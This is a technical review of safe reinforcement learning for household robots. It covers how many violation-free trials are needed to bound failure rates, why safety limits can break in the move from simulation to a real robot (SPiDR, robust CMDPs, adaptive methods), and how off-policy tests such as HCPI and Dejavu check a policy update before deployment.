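(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

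Fifty episodes without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%, which would mean almost three failures a day at 50 trips a day. SafeMimic had five trials for each chore, and even five without a failure couldn't rule out a rate of 45%.

After n episodes without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such episodes. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 episodes. Showing that a robot making 50 trips a day collides less than once a year would take about 55,000 trips without a collision, or three years for one robot. The same approximation works for time. SLAC's two tasks without violations lasted 100 minutes in total, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8 violations an hour.

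Comparing two methods takes much less robot practice than proving that either is safe. SEVI's drop from 35 events to 15 was clear after three sessions with each method. Existing hardware experiments therefore provide better evidence of which precautions help than of whether a robot is ready for a home.

The calculation also assumes that the robot's policy stays the same, but learning changes it. Fifty episodes without a violation may have involved 50 slightly different policies, and the next update could introduce a failure that none of them had. Restarting the count after each update would be safer but would require far more episodes.

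Testers learn less from 3,000 trips in one kitchen than from 3,000 trips in different kitchens. If one kitchen in ten has a glass table that the robot's cameras can't see, testers need to visit 29 kitchens to have a 95% chance of encountering one. Practice in a kitchen with a wooden table would never reveal the problem. A manufacturer could gather the trips quickly with a thousand robots, but the robots would have to work in homes as varied as its customers'.

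### Uncounted failures and human supervisors

Many robots learn on hardware without anyone publishing violation counts. The LEGO and air-hockey experiments described earlier are examples, and SOOPER's race-car result is an average cost, not a number of collisions. Success rates can't replace these counts, because successful runs in *SafeManip* also broke safety rules, although failed runs did so between 1.7 and 7 times as often per opportunity.

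A supervisor can make a dangerous robot look safe. Suppose a person stops the robot 20 times in a session and it never hits anything. Researchers could truthfully report no collisions, but if half of those stops prevented one, the robot would have had ten without supervision. Researchers should therefore publish the number of stops and the supervisor's rule for when to stop the robot, alongside the number of accidents.

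The rule matters because people also intervene to teach. Under the protocol in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator takes over completely for the first three to five episodes to show the robot how to do the task, and demonstrates the whole task again after five failed episodes in a row. Training this way would produce many interventions even if the robot never did anything dangerous. The 57% reduction in *UniIntervene* is also ambiguous, because shorter corrections would lower the share of steps under human control even if the person stepped in just as often.

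Supervisors also miss things. In *GAINS* (2026), a robot learned two real-world tasks with over 90% success after 35 to 60 minutes of practice with human interventions. Another method that learns from interventions did badly at plugging in a USB connector, probably because the person couldn't see the slot well and reacted late or wrongly. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) adds that constant supervision is tiring and expensive, which limits how long a robot can practise.

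Remote supervision, which 1X plans for NEO, would make these records harder to interpret. A month without accidents could mean that the robot had learned to avoid them or that an employee had prevented them. Outsiders could not tell which unless the company published how often its employees stepped in and why.

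## What happens to a safety limit when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot?

Training in simulation spares a household the worst of the robot's early mistakes. But the algorithm compares the safety limit with simulated costs, and the same policy can incur higher costs on a real robot. The robot may then exceed its limit on the first day, before it has learned anything in the home.

### Why the real cost can be higher

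A robot can stop too late if the real floor has less friction than the simulated one. A wheeled base that locks its wheels at 1 metre per second slides about 8.5 centimetres if the coefficient of friction is 0.6, and 17 centimetres if it is 0.3. A policy that learned on the grippier floor to brake 10 centimetres from a person's feet will hit them on the slippery one. Delay also increases the stopping distance. If commands reach the motors a tenth of a second later than in the simulator, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels an extra 5 centimetres before it reacts.

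Simulators also simplify contact. If the gripper's real pads are three times as stiff as the simulated ones, closing the fingers by the same distance squeezes a glass three times as hard. A simulator can also give the policy exact positions, while a real camera may misplace a vase by 2 centimetres or miss a glass door.

Errors like these can also make the real cost lower than the simulated one. But training maximises reward within the budget, so it tends to favour behaviour whose harm the simulator underestimates, and it often uses up the whole budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A robot chooses between two actions, and either may lead to a situation that brings both reward and cost. Suppose the bolder action leads there 51% of the time in every simulator and the other action 50%, while the real figures are 52% and 51%. If the budget allows exactly 51%, training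 selects the bolder action and the real robot breaks the limit. The other action would have stayed within the limit, but it earned less reward in every simulator. The same failure can occur however small the simulators' error is.

### Averaging across simulators

The usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap is domain randomization, which trains one policy in many simulators with different friction, masses or motor strengths. In constrained learning, the policy has to stay within the safety limit on average across these simulators.

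Suppose a policy has expected costs of 0, 0 and 3 in three equally likely simulators. The average is 1, so the policy meets a budget of 1, but if the real robot behaves like the third simulator, its expected cost is 3. Adding simulators can make this worse. With three more in which the policy's expected cost is 0, the average falls to 0.5, and training could accept a policy with an expected cost of 6 in the third simulator.

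A policy can meet its safety limit in training and exceed it in new environments. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards while keeping its safety cost within a budget of 10. With domain randomization, the cost averaged 9.6 in training and 35.9 in 64 new simulated environments that differed from the training ones to varying degrees. A policy trained in a single simulator did about as badly in the new environments, averaging 29.6.

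Randomizing more widely doesn't always help. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated race car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, domain randomization still produced policies that exceeded the budget in the test simulator.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) keeps the randomized simulators but penalizes the policy for visiting states where they might be wrong. Two researchers who worked on ActSafe and SOOPER helped develop it.

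The method starts from a bound on the real cost:

real J_c(π) ≤ average simulated J_c(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D

D is the average *mismatch* between the simulators and reality over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. As and colleagues measure the mismatch for one situation and action by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. If a simulator always predicts that a mug stops at 10 centimetres and the mug really stops at 12, the distance is 2 centimetres. L is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change as the state changes.

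The bound comes from adding up small errors. At each step, the real robot ends up slightly away from the position the simulator predicts, and its future cost can differ from the simulated cost by at most L times that distance. Summing these differences over the whole run, with later ones discounted, gives the factor γ / (1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.99, which makes the factor 99, and L is 10 per metre, so moving the robot by a centimetre changes its expected future cost by at most 0.1. If the simulators are wrong by 0.5 millimetres per step on average, the second term is 99 × 10 × 0.0005, or about 0.5. A policy with a simulated cost of 0.6 could therefore have a real cost of up to 1.1, which exceeds the budget of 1. If a policy with the same simulated cost stays where the simulators are accurate to 0.2 millimetres, its real cost is at most 0.8.

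### Disagreement in place of mismatch

Nobody can calculate the mismatch without data from the real robot. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement among simulators, which a computer can measure during training. At each simulated step, the algorithm takes the robot's state and proposed action and runs that single step in n other simulators with different physical parameters. It calculates the variance of the predictions for each state variable and adds the variances up to get v. The cost that the policy trains on includes a penalty for this disagreement, much as SOOPER penalises its model's uncertainty:

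c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

Here λ is a fixed weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose four simulators predict that a mug on a tray will slide by 2, 2, 6 and 6 millimetres. The variance is 4, so λ = 0.05 adds 0.2 to the step's cost. If all four predicted 4 millimetres, the variance would be zero and nothing would be added.

The policy in the earlier example, with costs of 0, 0 and 3, exactly used up its budget of 1. Any penalty now puts it over budget, so training has to find another policy, perhaps one that drives more slowly where the simulators disagree.

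The rest of training stays the same, and designers can use any algorithm for constrained learning. Experiments by As and colleagues used three, including a Lagrangian method and CRPO. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within its safety limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

### What the theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget with the penalty also meets it on the real robot. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, that the mismatch is finite, and that expected future cost changes smoothly with the state. The smoothness assumption is as doubtful in a kitchen as SOOPER's similar one.

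This theorem covers an ideal penalty, based on the largest mismatch of any simulator. A second theorem connects that mismatch to the disagreement v. With high probability,

mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The terms with n shrink as the number of simulators grows, but the ε term doesn't, because ε measures how far reality and each simulator may be from the average of all the simulators. The theorem also assumes that the states the robot can reach have a bounded range and that the simulators never agree perfectly. Designers could cover the extra terms by raising λ if they knew the constants, but nobody knows them for a kitchen.

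In practice, As and colleagues chose λ partly by experiment. They measured the typical size of v in simulation and picked a range of λ that made the penalty about as large as the cost. On the real robot, they began with the largest value and lowered it until the real cost came close to the budget. They call the transfer "zero-shot", meaning it needs no real data, because the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough. The term fits a very cautious first policy, but the better-performing policies depended on trials on the robot. In a home, lowering λ one step too far would make the robot exceed the limit for a time.

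### Costs on real robots

One hardware test used a remote-controlled race car on a task much like SOOPER's, and the other used a four-legged Unitree Go1 that followed walking commands. Each policy trained only in simulation, then ran five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget on both real robots. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. Because As and colleagues report these costs only in graphs, the direction of the result is clearer than its exact size. The result also held on the Go1 with a second learning algorithm.

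SPiDR's caution sacrificed little reward. On the Go1, SPiDR lost about as much reward when moved to hardware as domain randomization did. On the car it earned more, because the other policies drove fast and often overshot the goal. Another method, RAMU, followed the commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. But RAMU was trained with one simulator and its default settings, and As and colleagues think it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

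They also tried a simpler precaution on the car, training with a smaller budget. Cutting the simulated budget to 7.5 or to zero lowered the real cost, but not enough. At zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the budget. A smaller budget also requires the same caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate.

These results are encouraging, but ten trials of one policy without a fall can't rule out a fall rate of 26%. The costs also don't directly measure harm in a home. On the Go1, each step was assigned a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other.

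*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a larger hardware test. A wheeled Clearpath Jackal, with a policy trained under a CVaR limit, made 500 real trips through a laboratory. It reached its destination in 90.0% of them, down from 98.3% in simulation, which the paper attributes to conditions such as sensor noise and motor delays. Its safety rate hardly changed, at 99.2% on hardware and 99.1% in simulation. A cautious policy can therefore reach its destination less often on a real robot without becoming more dangerous. If the safety rate refers to trips, four of the 500 were unsafe, and a home robot with the same rate and 50 trips a day would have an unsafe trip every two or three days. Because the laboratory matched the simulated layout, the test covered errors in physics and sensing but not unfamiliar surroundings.

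### A wet floor, or a child who grabs the arm

Disagreement among simulators reflects only the uncertainty that designers built into them. Suppose the designers vary the friction coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8, and somebody mops the kitchen, which lowers it to 0.2. For a robot braking from 1 metre per second, the simulators predict a slide of 6.4 to 8.5 centimetres. These predictions differ by about 2 centimetres, so the penalty for disagreement is small, but the real robot slides more than 25 centimetres.

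A child who grabs the arm is a harder case. If no simulator contains a child, their predictions of where the arm will go next will all be similar, so the penalty will be close to zero even though the predictions are worthless. The second theorem also no longer applies, because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between reality and the simulators, and this is infinite if something that can happen in reality has zero probability in every simulator.

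SPiDR did meet the budget in all six simulated tests where As and colleagues changed properties that had stayed fixed during training, such as the length of a walking robot's torso or the friction under a four-legged one. The car trained with a simple model that ignored the forces on its tyres, then drove in a simulator that included them. Domain randomization failed every test.

The probable reason is that a few kinds of behaviour are risky under many different errors. In a simulation of a pole balancing on a cart, As and colleagues found that the simulators disagreed more about forceful commands, and most when the pole was almost upright and about to tip. Penalising disagreement therefore trains the policy to move more gently, even if the simulators vary the wrong property. A home robot trained this way might drive more slowly and slide less on a wet floor. It might also pull less hard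 on a child's hand, but it would not have learned whether to stop, let go or back away.

### Planning for the worst model

A *robust CMDP* applies the limit to the worst simulator instead of the average. Designers choose a set of possible models P, called the uncertainty set, and look for the policy that solves

maximise min_P J_r(π, P) subject to max_P J_c(π, P) ≤ d

The policy with costs of 0, 0 and 3 has a worst cost of 3, which exceeds the budget of 1. A policy with costs of 0.9, 0.9 and 1 is acceptable, although its average cost is only slightly lower. The guarantee covers every model in the set but no others.

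The drawback is that the robot must treat every floor as the worst one in the set. If the set includes a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a robot that could safely brake from 1 metre per second at a coefficient of 0.6 has to drive at about 0.58 metres per second everywhere, even on dry carpet. The mathematics is also harder, because the model that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for safety cost.

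Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, collect data in one ordinary environment instead of building a set of simulators. A separate network then alters each movement the robot recorded to make its consequences as bad as possible, within an average change of 2%. The critics learn from the altered records, so the robot never experiences these worse outcomes. If the arm moved 10 centimetres towards a vase, for example, the safety critic might learn from a movement of 10.2 centimetres.

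Queeney and colleagues trained policies on five simulated tasks and tested them in versions of those tasks with altered physics. The table shows the share of cases in which a policy stayed within its safety limit, along with its cost and reward relative to standard constrained learning.

| Method | Limit met | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
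| Altered records | 87% | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Adversary takes 10% of actions in training | 88% | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Adversary takes 5% of actions in training | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization, wrong property varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Domain randomization earned the most reward, but it had an advantage because its training covered half of the test environments. When training varied a different property from the one that changed in the test, domain randomization was hardly safer than standard learning.

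Training on the altered records gave much better protection, though the policies still broke the limit in 13% of cases. These policies earned more reward than standard ones on average, because standard policies did badly when the physics changed, but they usually earned less in the original environment. Training with the adversary produced policies that were about as safe, but it caused the highest safety costs during training on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. Those costs don't matter in a simulator, but they would rule the method out for practice in a home.

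Designers can also base the uncertainty set on data. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state and lets the true probabilities differ from the estimates by a total of

α = √((2/n) ln(2^S × SA / δ))

where n is the number of times the robot has tried that action in that state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed chance that the set misses the truth. For 100 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, reducing α to 0.1 takes about 15,700 tries of every action in every state. With less data the set is wider, and the robot has to plan for more unlikely disasters.

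Bossens trains an adversary that starts from the estimated dynamics and gradually makes them worse for both reward and cost. An earlier method trained against the worst case for only one of the two, and did so from the start, which could make early learning too hard. Bossens tested his method on perturbed inventory-management and navigation tasks, not on a physical robot. Queeney and colleagues also tested only differences between simulated environments.

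### A better simulator or a few real trials

Two older methods gather more information before they commit to a policy. Their developers tested both on real robots, according to As and colleagues.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a stage between ordinary training and the real robot, in which the policy continues to learn in a more accurate simulator. For a home robot, this could be a detailed model of a few kitchens, with realistic camera images and delays. This stage catches errors that don't appear in the first simulator, but it takes far more computing, and the policy still can't learn to handle a hazard such as a wet floor unless the simulator includes it.

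SafeAPT (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) trains a collection of different policies in simulation, then chooses among them on the real robot by safe Bayesian optimization. A statistical model uses the results of tested policies to predict how untested ones will do. Suppose the collection holds 50 ways of carrying a tray. The robot could begin with a slow one, and if it spills less than the simulator predicted, the model might then rate slightly faster ones as safe. This corrects for simulation errors, even in properties that were never varied in simulation, as long as the errors show up in the trials. But the robot spends time on trials with policies that may be slower than its final choice, and it can't do better than the best policy in its collection.

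### Working out the home's dynamics during deployment

A policy that doesn't adapt to each home has to compromise if, for example, a slippery floor calls for early braking and a carpet for late braking. Han and Feng's method estimates the properties of the real environment from the robot's first movements and makes the robot act with extra caution until the estimate is reliable.

During training in 2,048 simulated environments, an encoder network learns to turn a batch of experience (states, actions, next states, rewards and costs) into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises how the environment behaves. The policy takes z as an extra input, so one network can make the robot brake early in some environments and late in others. When the robot enters a new environment, the policy's weights stay fixed, but the encoder updates z as data arrive.

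An early estimate of z may be poor. Han and Feng show that the cost is then at most

d + L_c ε(N)

where ε(N) is the expected error in z after N observations and L_c is how strongly that error can affect the cost. To offset the second term, the robot judges actions by the CVaR of their predicted cost, with α = 1 − η, so a higher η makes it more cautious. Suppose the budget is 10 and the second term is 3 at first. The robot needs an η that lowers its expected cost by at least 3. Once more data have reduced the term to 0.5, it can choose a smaller η and work faster.

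The table shows average results in new simulated environments.

| Method | Reaching a goal: cost (limit 10) | Reward | Driving: cost (limit 20) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust training | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| Single simulator | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |

Only Han and Feng's method met both limits, but on the goal task it earned 40% less reward than domain randomization. SPiDR slightly exceeded that task's limit, by less than the reported variation in its results, and it stayed within the limit in As and colleagues' own version of the task. Driving rewards varied so much that the lead of Han and Feng's method over SPiDR is uncertain. The robust method in this comparison may have done so poorly because it had trained against misleading observations rather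 than altered dynamics.

Without the early caution, the robot exceeded its limit on the goal task at first, and its cost fell only as z improved.

All of these environments were simulated, so nobody has yet counted this method's violations on a real robot. Han and Feng prove that a safe level of caution exists once the robot has made enough observations, but the proof doesn't cover the trips on which it collects those observations. They choose the early settings from simulations, which could be wrong in the same way as the policy. The encoder needs to observe costs, so a detector that misses collisions would give it false information about the home.

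The theory assumes that the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators, although the method stayed under its limit on the goal task even in environments well outside that range. It also assumes that the environment doesn't change. If somebody mops the floor halfway through the evening, the robot will already have become less cautious based on data from the dry floor. Han and Feng leave such changes to future work and suggest adding a detector for them, using the example of a road that turns from dry to icy.

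## Can an update be tested before the robot acts on it?

A robot can keep using a policy that already meets its limit while engineers train a replacement elsewhere. The engineers can then use records of the current policy's behaviour to estimate how well the replacement would have kept to that limit. The robot switches only if this estimate shows, with high confidence, that the new policy will stay within the limit.

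### Reweighting a two-step episode

Suppose a robot carries a tray through two doorways and is allowed an average of at most 0.12 spills per trip. At each doorway, its current policy has it drive fast with probability 0.2 and slowly otherwise. A candidate policy would raise that probability to 0.4. The tray spills only if the robot drives fast through both doorways, but the engineers don't know that.

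*Importance weighting*, also called importance sampling, estimates the candidate's cost from trips made by the present policy. Each trip counts more if the candidate would have been more likely to make the same choices:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_old(a₂ | s₂)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. A fast choice contributes 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and a slow choice contributes 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

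| Choices | Share of recorded trips | Weight | Spills | Share × weight × spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4% | 4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Fast, slow | 16% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, fast | 16% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, slow | 64% | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 |

The present policy spills on 4% of trips, but the candidate's true expected spill rate, given by the weighted average, is 16%. The engineers can reject the candidate without running it.

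The weights contain only the action probabilities under the two policies. The chance that a fast turn tips the tray is the same under both policies, so it cancels out, and the engineers don't need an accurate model of the home.

However, the present policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If the robot always picks up glasses by the rim, its records contain no breakages from the stem grip, so the weighted average leaves them out. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that the estimate is then too low. Underestimating reward is cautious, but underestimating cost is dangerous. The present policy therefore needs some randomness, and the household has to accept the effects of that randomness.

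### Why the weights become unreliable over long tasks

The weights always average 1, but they spread out quickly because the weights from each step are multiplied together. If the robot faces the same choice at every step, the variance of the weights after T steps is 1.25ᵀ − 1. That is 0.56 after two steps and about 70,000 after 50 steps, which take one second at 50 commands a second.

In a 50-step episode, the present policy would typically choose the fast action 10 times, which gives a weight of about 0.01. The candidate would typically choose it 20 times, which gives a weight of about 190, but the present policy chooses it that often in only about one episode in 1,000. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a few rare episodes, and a small sample may contain none of them.

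Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild assumptions, the variance of this plain estimate grows exponentially with the length of the task. A common remedy is *per-decision* weighting, which weights each cost only by the choices made up to that point, since a spill at the first doorway, for example, can't depend on the robot's speed at the second. This often helps, but in one two-step example it doubled the variance from 0.12 to 0.24, because errors at different steps no longer offset each other.

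Another remedy is to compare how often the two policies reach each situation, instead of multiplying the probabilities of their choices. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the variance then grows no faster than the square of the task length. But their analysis assumes those frequencies are known, and a robot in a kitchen would have to estimate them.

### High-confidence policy improvement

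A weighted average is only an estimate, so a safe test also has to allow for bad luck. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), the method that Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this in three steps:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the recorded episodes and uses them to choose one candidate.
2. It uses the other four fifths to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's expected return, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%.
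3. It returns the candidate if the bound is above the required level, and otherwise reports "no solution found".

The split prevents the algorithm from choosing a candidate that merely looks good in the test data. If each test had a 5% chance of accepting a bad candidate, testing two candidates on the same episodes could raise the chance of accepting a bad one to 10%. With hundreds of candidates, some bad ones would probably pass by luck.

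The strictest version of HCPI uses a bound from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) that doesn't assume the average follows a bell curve. On Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, this version could improve the policy safely with 900 episodes, or 400 with extra precautions against overfitting. Looser versions needed as few as 50. All of them wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

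HCPI guards against a fall in return, but the same approach can check a safety budget. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does so with importance weights and a t-test, a standard way to calculate a confidence bound. The t-test is risky with little data. In the tray example, there is a 44% chance that 20 recorded trips contain no spill. If none does, every weighted cost is zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero and the unsafe candidate passes. A sound test has to allow for large costs that haven't appeared in the data yet.

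### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the test to harms that users define themselves. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

Pr(g(new policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g measures undesirable behaviour and δ is the allowed chance of error. In their reinforcement learning version, g is the expected increase in harm compared with the present policy. A user only has to recognise the harm, for example by marking each day on which the robot frightened the cat. The algorithm then looks for a better policy that, with high probability, doesn't make such days more common.

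Thomas and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy chose insulin doses before meals. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never did so, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of daily data. They present this only as a proof of principle and say that the framework doesn't prevent harms that the user never considered.

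Both methods limit the chance of error only in a single test, so their guarantees weaken with every update, as Mestres and colleagues' did. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

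### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a method called Dejavu that limits the chance of error over an unlimited number of updates. A simulator trains each candidate, starting from the present policy and penalising large departures from it. The candidate is then frozen, and the algorithm scores it on episodes that the present policy has recorded in the real environment. For each episode, the score is

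X = Σₜ γᵗ w̄ₜ cₜ

where cₜ is the cost at step t and w̄ₜ is the per-decision weight, capped at a fixed maximum. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the average score and adds a small allowance for costs after the recording ends. If the total is within the budget, the robot switches to the candidate. Otherwise it keeps its present policy and records more episodes, until the candidate passes or the test reaches its data limit.

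A bad simulator can't make this test less safe, because the simulator isn't used to score candidates. It only produces worse candidates, which need more data to pass or never pass.

### A bound that can be checked at any time

An ordinary 95% bound is valid only if the amount of data is fixed in advance. If engineers check it every evening and stop as soon as the candidate passes, an unsafe candidate has many chances to pass by chance. Dejavu avoids this problem with a calculation based on betting.

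Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is safe. Let Y be an episode's score divided by the highest possible score, and let m be the budget on the same scale. After each episode, the gambler's money K changes to

K × (1 + λ(m − Y))

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the episode's result is known. With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, an episode without any cost multiplies the money by 1.1, and one with the highest possible score multiplies it by 0.6.

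The bets are fair if the candidate's average is exactly at the budget, and the money tends to shrink if the average is over budget. In either case, the chance that the money reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The robot can therefore accept the candidate whenever the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is over budget. In this example, 32 episodes in a row without cost would be enough.

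### One allowance for all future updates

To cover a whole series of tests, the designers choose a total allowance for error and divide it into ever smaller shares. The simplest schedule gives test k the share

α / (k(k + 1))

With a total α of 0.075, the first three tests get 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625. The first K shares add up to 0.075 × K / (K + 1), so the total stays below 0.075 however many tests follow.

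Smaller shares require more evidence, but the amount needed grows slowly. In the betting example, the first three tests would need 35, 46 and 54 episodes without cost, and the hundredth would need 124.

Dejavu's own schedule wastes less of the allowance. It starts with a smaller share, 0.01875, and carries the share forward whenever a candidate passes. The next test gets about 0.027 after one success and about 0.032 after two. If every candidate passes, the share approaches 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero. The guarantee still holds because only the first unsafe promotion counts against it. If the last candidate promoted was safe, its share is still unused, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later promotions don't count.

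When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded episodes to test the next one. To keep the tests valid, it fixes their shares before recording begins and doesn't let candidates learn from those episodes or from earlier test results on them. A robot using Dejavu therefore can't train on what it's currently recording in the home, although it could train on data from policies it has already replaced.

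Tangri and Calliess also allow a 2.5% chance that the first policy is unsafe. In total, the chance that the robot *ever* uses a policy over its budget is at most 10%. If 1,000 households each ran their own series of tests, we would expect at most 100 to get such a policy at some point. The algorithm has no step for withdrawing an unsafe policy that has passed, so the robot would keep using it until another candidate replaced it.

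### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu in simulations of a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal among 16 hazards, and a walker crossing a frozen lake with icy tiles. They ran each method 20 times per benchmark. The "production" environments, which stood in for reality, were also simulated but differed from the training simulator. The two robots had changes in properties such as motor strength and mass, and moves on the lake were less likely to succeed.

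Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was safe but barely changed the policy. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among simulators, was also safe but earned less than Dejavu, even though the researchers had tuned its penalty for each production environment. CPO, which learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

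The comparison with HCPI doesn't show how much better Dejavu's test is, because the candidate policies were trained differently. Dejavu's had about four million steps of simulated practice before each test, while HCPI's learned from a fifth of the production data. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 10% limit. Even if none of them produced an unsafe policy, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

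The experiments also depart from the theorem, which assumes that no weight reaches the cap. Tangri and Calliess set the cap at about 2.72. In the tray example, that cap would reduce the weight of the fast trips from 4 to 2.72 and the candidate's estimated cost from 0.16 to 0.109. This estimate is below the budget of 0.12, so with enough data the unsafe candidate would pass the test.

Engineers can check for this problem by averaging the capped weights, which should give 1. In the tray example the average is 0.95. In the experiments it was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the goal task and 0.98 for the lake. If the running robot's shortfall were the same at every step, the test could underestimate cost by as much as 20 under the theorem, when the limit was 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because separate evaluations of the deployed policies supported Dejavu's safety. But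 that evidence comes from simulation and does not follow from the theorem.

### Would the test work in a home?

Dejavu needs a safe policy to start with, and somebody has to run that policy to establish that it is safe. For the two simulated robots, this check used 256 episodes. Inspecting the training data can't replace it. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) can certify which episodes go into a training set, but acknowledges that this doesn't limit the cost of the resulting policy. Some training runs went wrong even with acceptable data, and only running the policy revealed it.

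The test also assumes that episodes are independent and start from the same range of situations, but in a home, a spill on one trip can leave the floor slippery for the next. The dynamics must stay fixed too, or old records will no longer describe the home accurately. Tangri and Calliess name changing dynamics and continuous operation without resets as future work.

Small, careful movements also limit how much each update can change the policy. Suppose a motor command varies randomly by about 1 millimetre, and an update shifts its average by 0.045 millimetres. Over 1,000 steps, that shift would typically make the weights vary by a factor of about four in either direction. A policy with less random variation would be safer around glassware, but its updates would have to be even smaller.

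The largest obstacle is the amount of data. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million production steps per run for the running robot, or about 9,600 episodes. A robot that makes 50 trips a day would need more than six months to record that many. Tangri and Calliess also prove that a candidate needs, on average, at least

2 ln(1 / α) × (R − d) / s

episodes to pass, where α is the test's share of the allowance, R is the highest possible score, d is the budget, and s is the distance between the candidate's cost and the budget.

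Suppose the fetching robot records at most one collision per trip, the budget is 0.02 collisions per trip, and a candidate policy collides half as often as the budget allows. With the same cap on the weights and a share of 0.0375, the candidate needs at least 1,800 trips to pass, or five weeks. If the budget is one collision a year, the minimum is about 650,000 trips, or 36 years. Pooling records from many robots would shorten the wait, but the test would show only that the policy is safe on average across those homes, not in each one.

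A candidate that passes has only met a limit on average recorded cost, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The test is most practical for minor harms that happen often enough to measure. For example, with the tray's budget of 0.12 spills per trip, a candidate that averaged 0.06 could pass after about 280 trips, which takes less than a week.

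## Do safety limits last when the home changes and the robot keeps learning?

A robot that met its safety limit last month may break it this month because the home or the robot has changed. Tests of an update such as Dejavu rely on the home still behaving as it did when the robot recorded its data. Further learning can also erase cautious behaviour that the robot no longer practises. Engineers can freeze parts of the system to prevent this, but those parts then go out of date.

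### A new rug, heavier plates and an owner in a hurry

Suppose the dish-clearing robot meets its budget of 0.02 hard collisions per session, and then the family lays a rug in front of the dishwasher. The rug slips on the polished floor, so the robot's base travels further when it brakes. The policy sends the same commands as before, but some now make the base hit a cabinet. The safety critic learned on the bare floor, so it still rates those commands as safe.

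Next, the family buys stoneware plates. If a full load of them doubles the mass the arm has to stop, the arm needs twice the distance to stop with the same braking force, perhaps 10 centimetres instead of 5. A safety filter that still assumes the old mass will make the arm brake too late.

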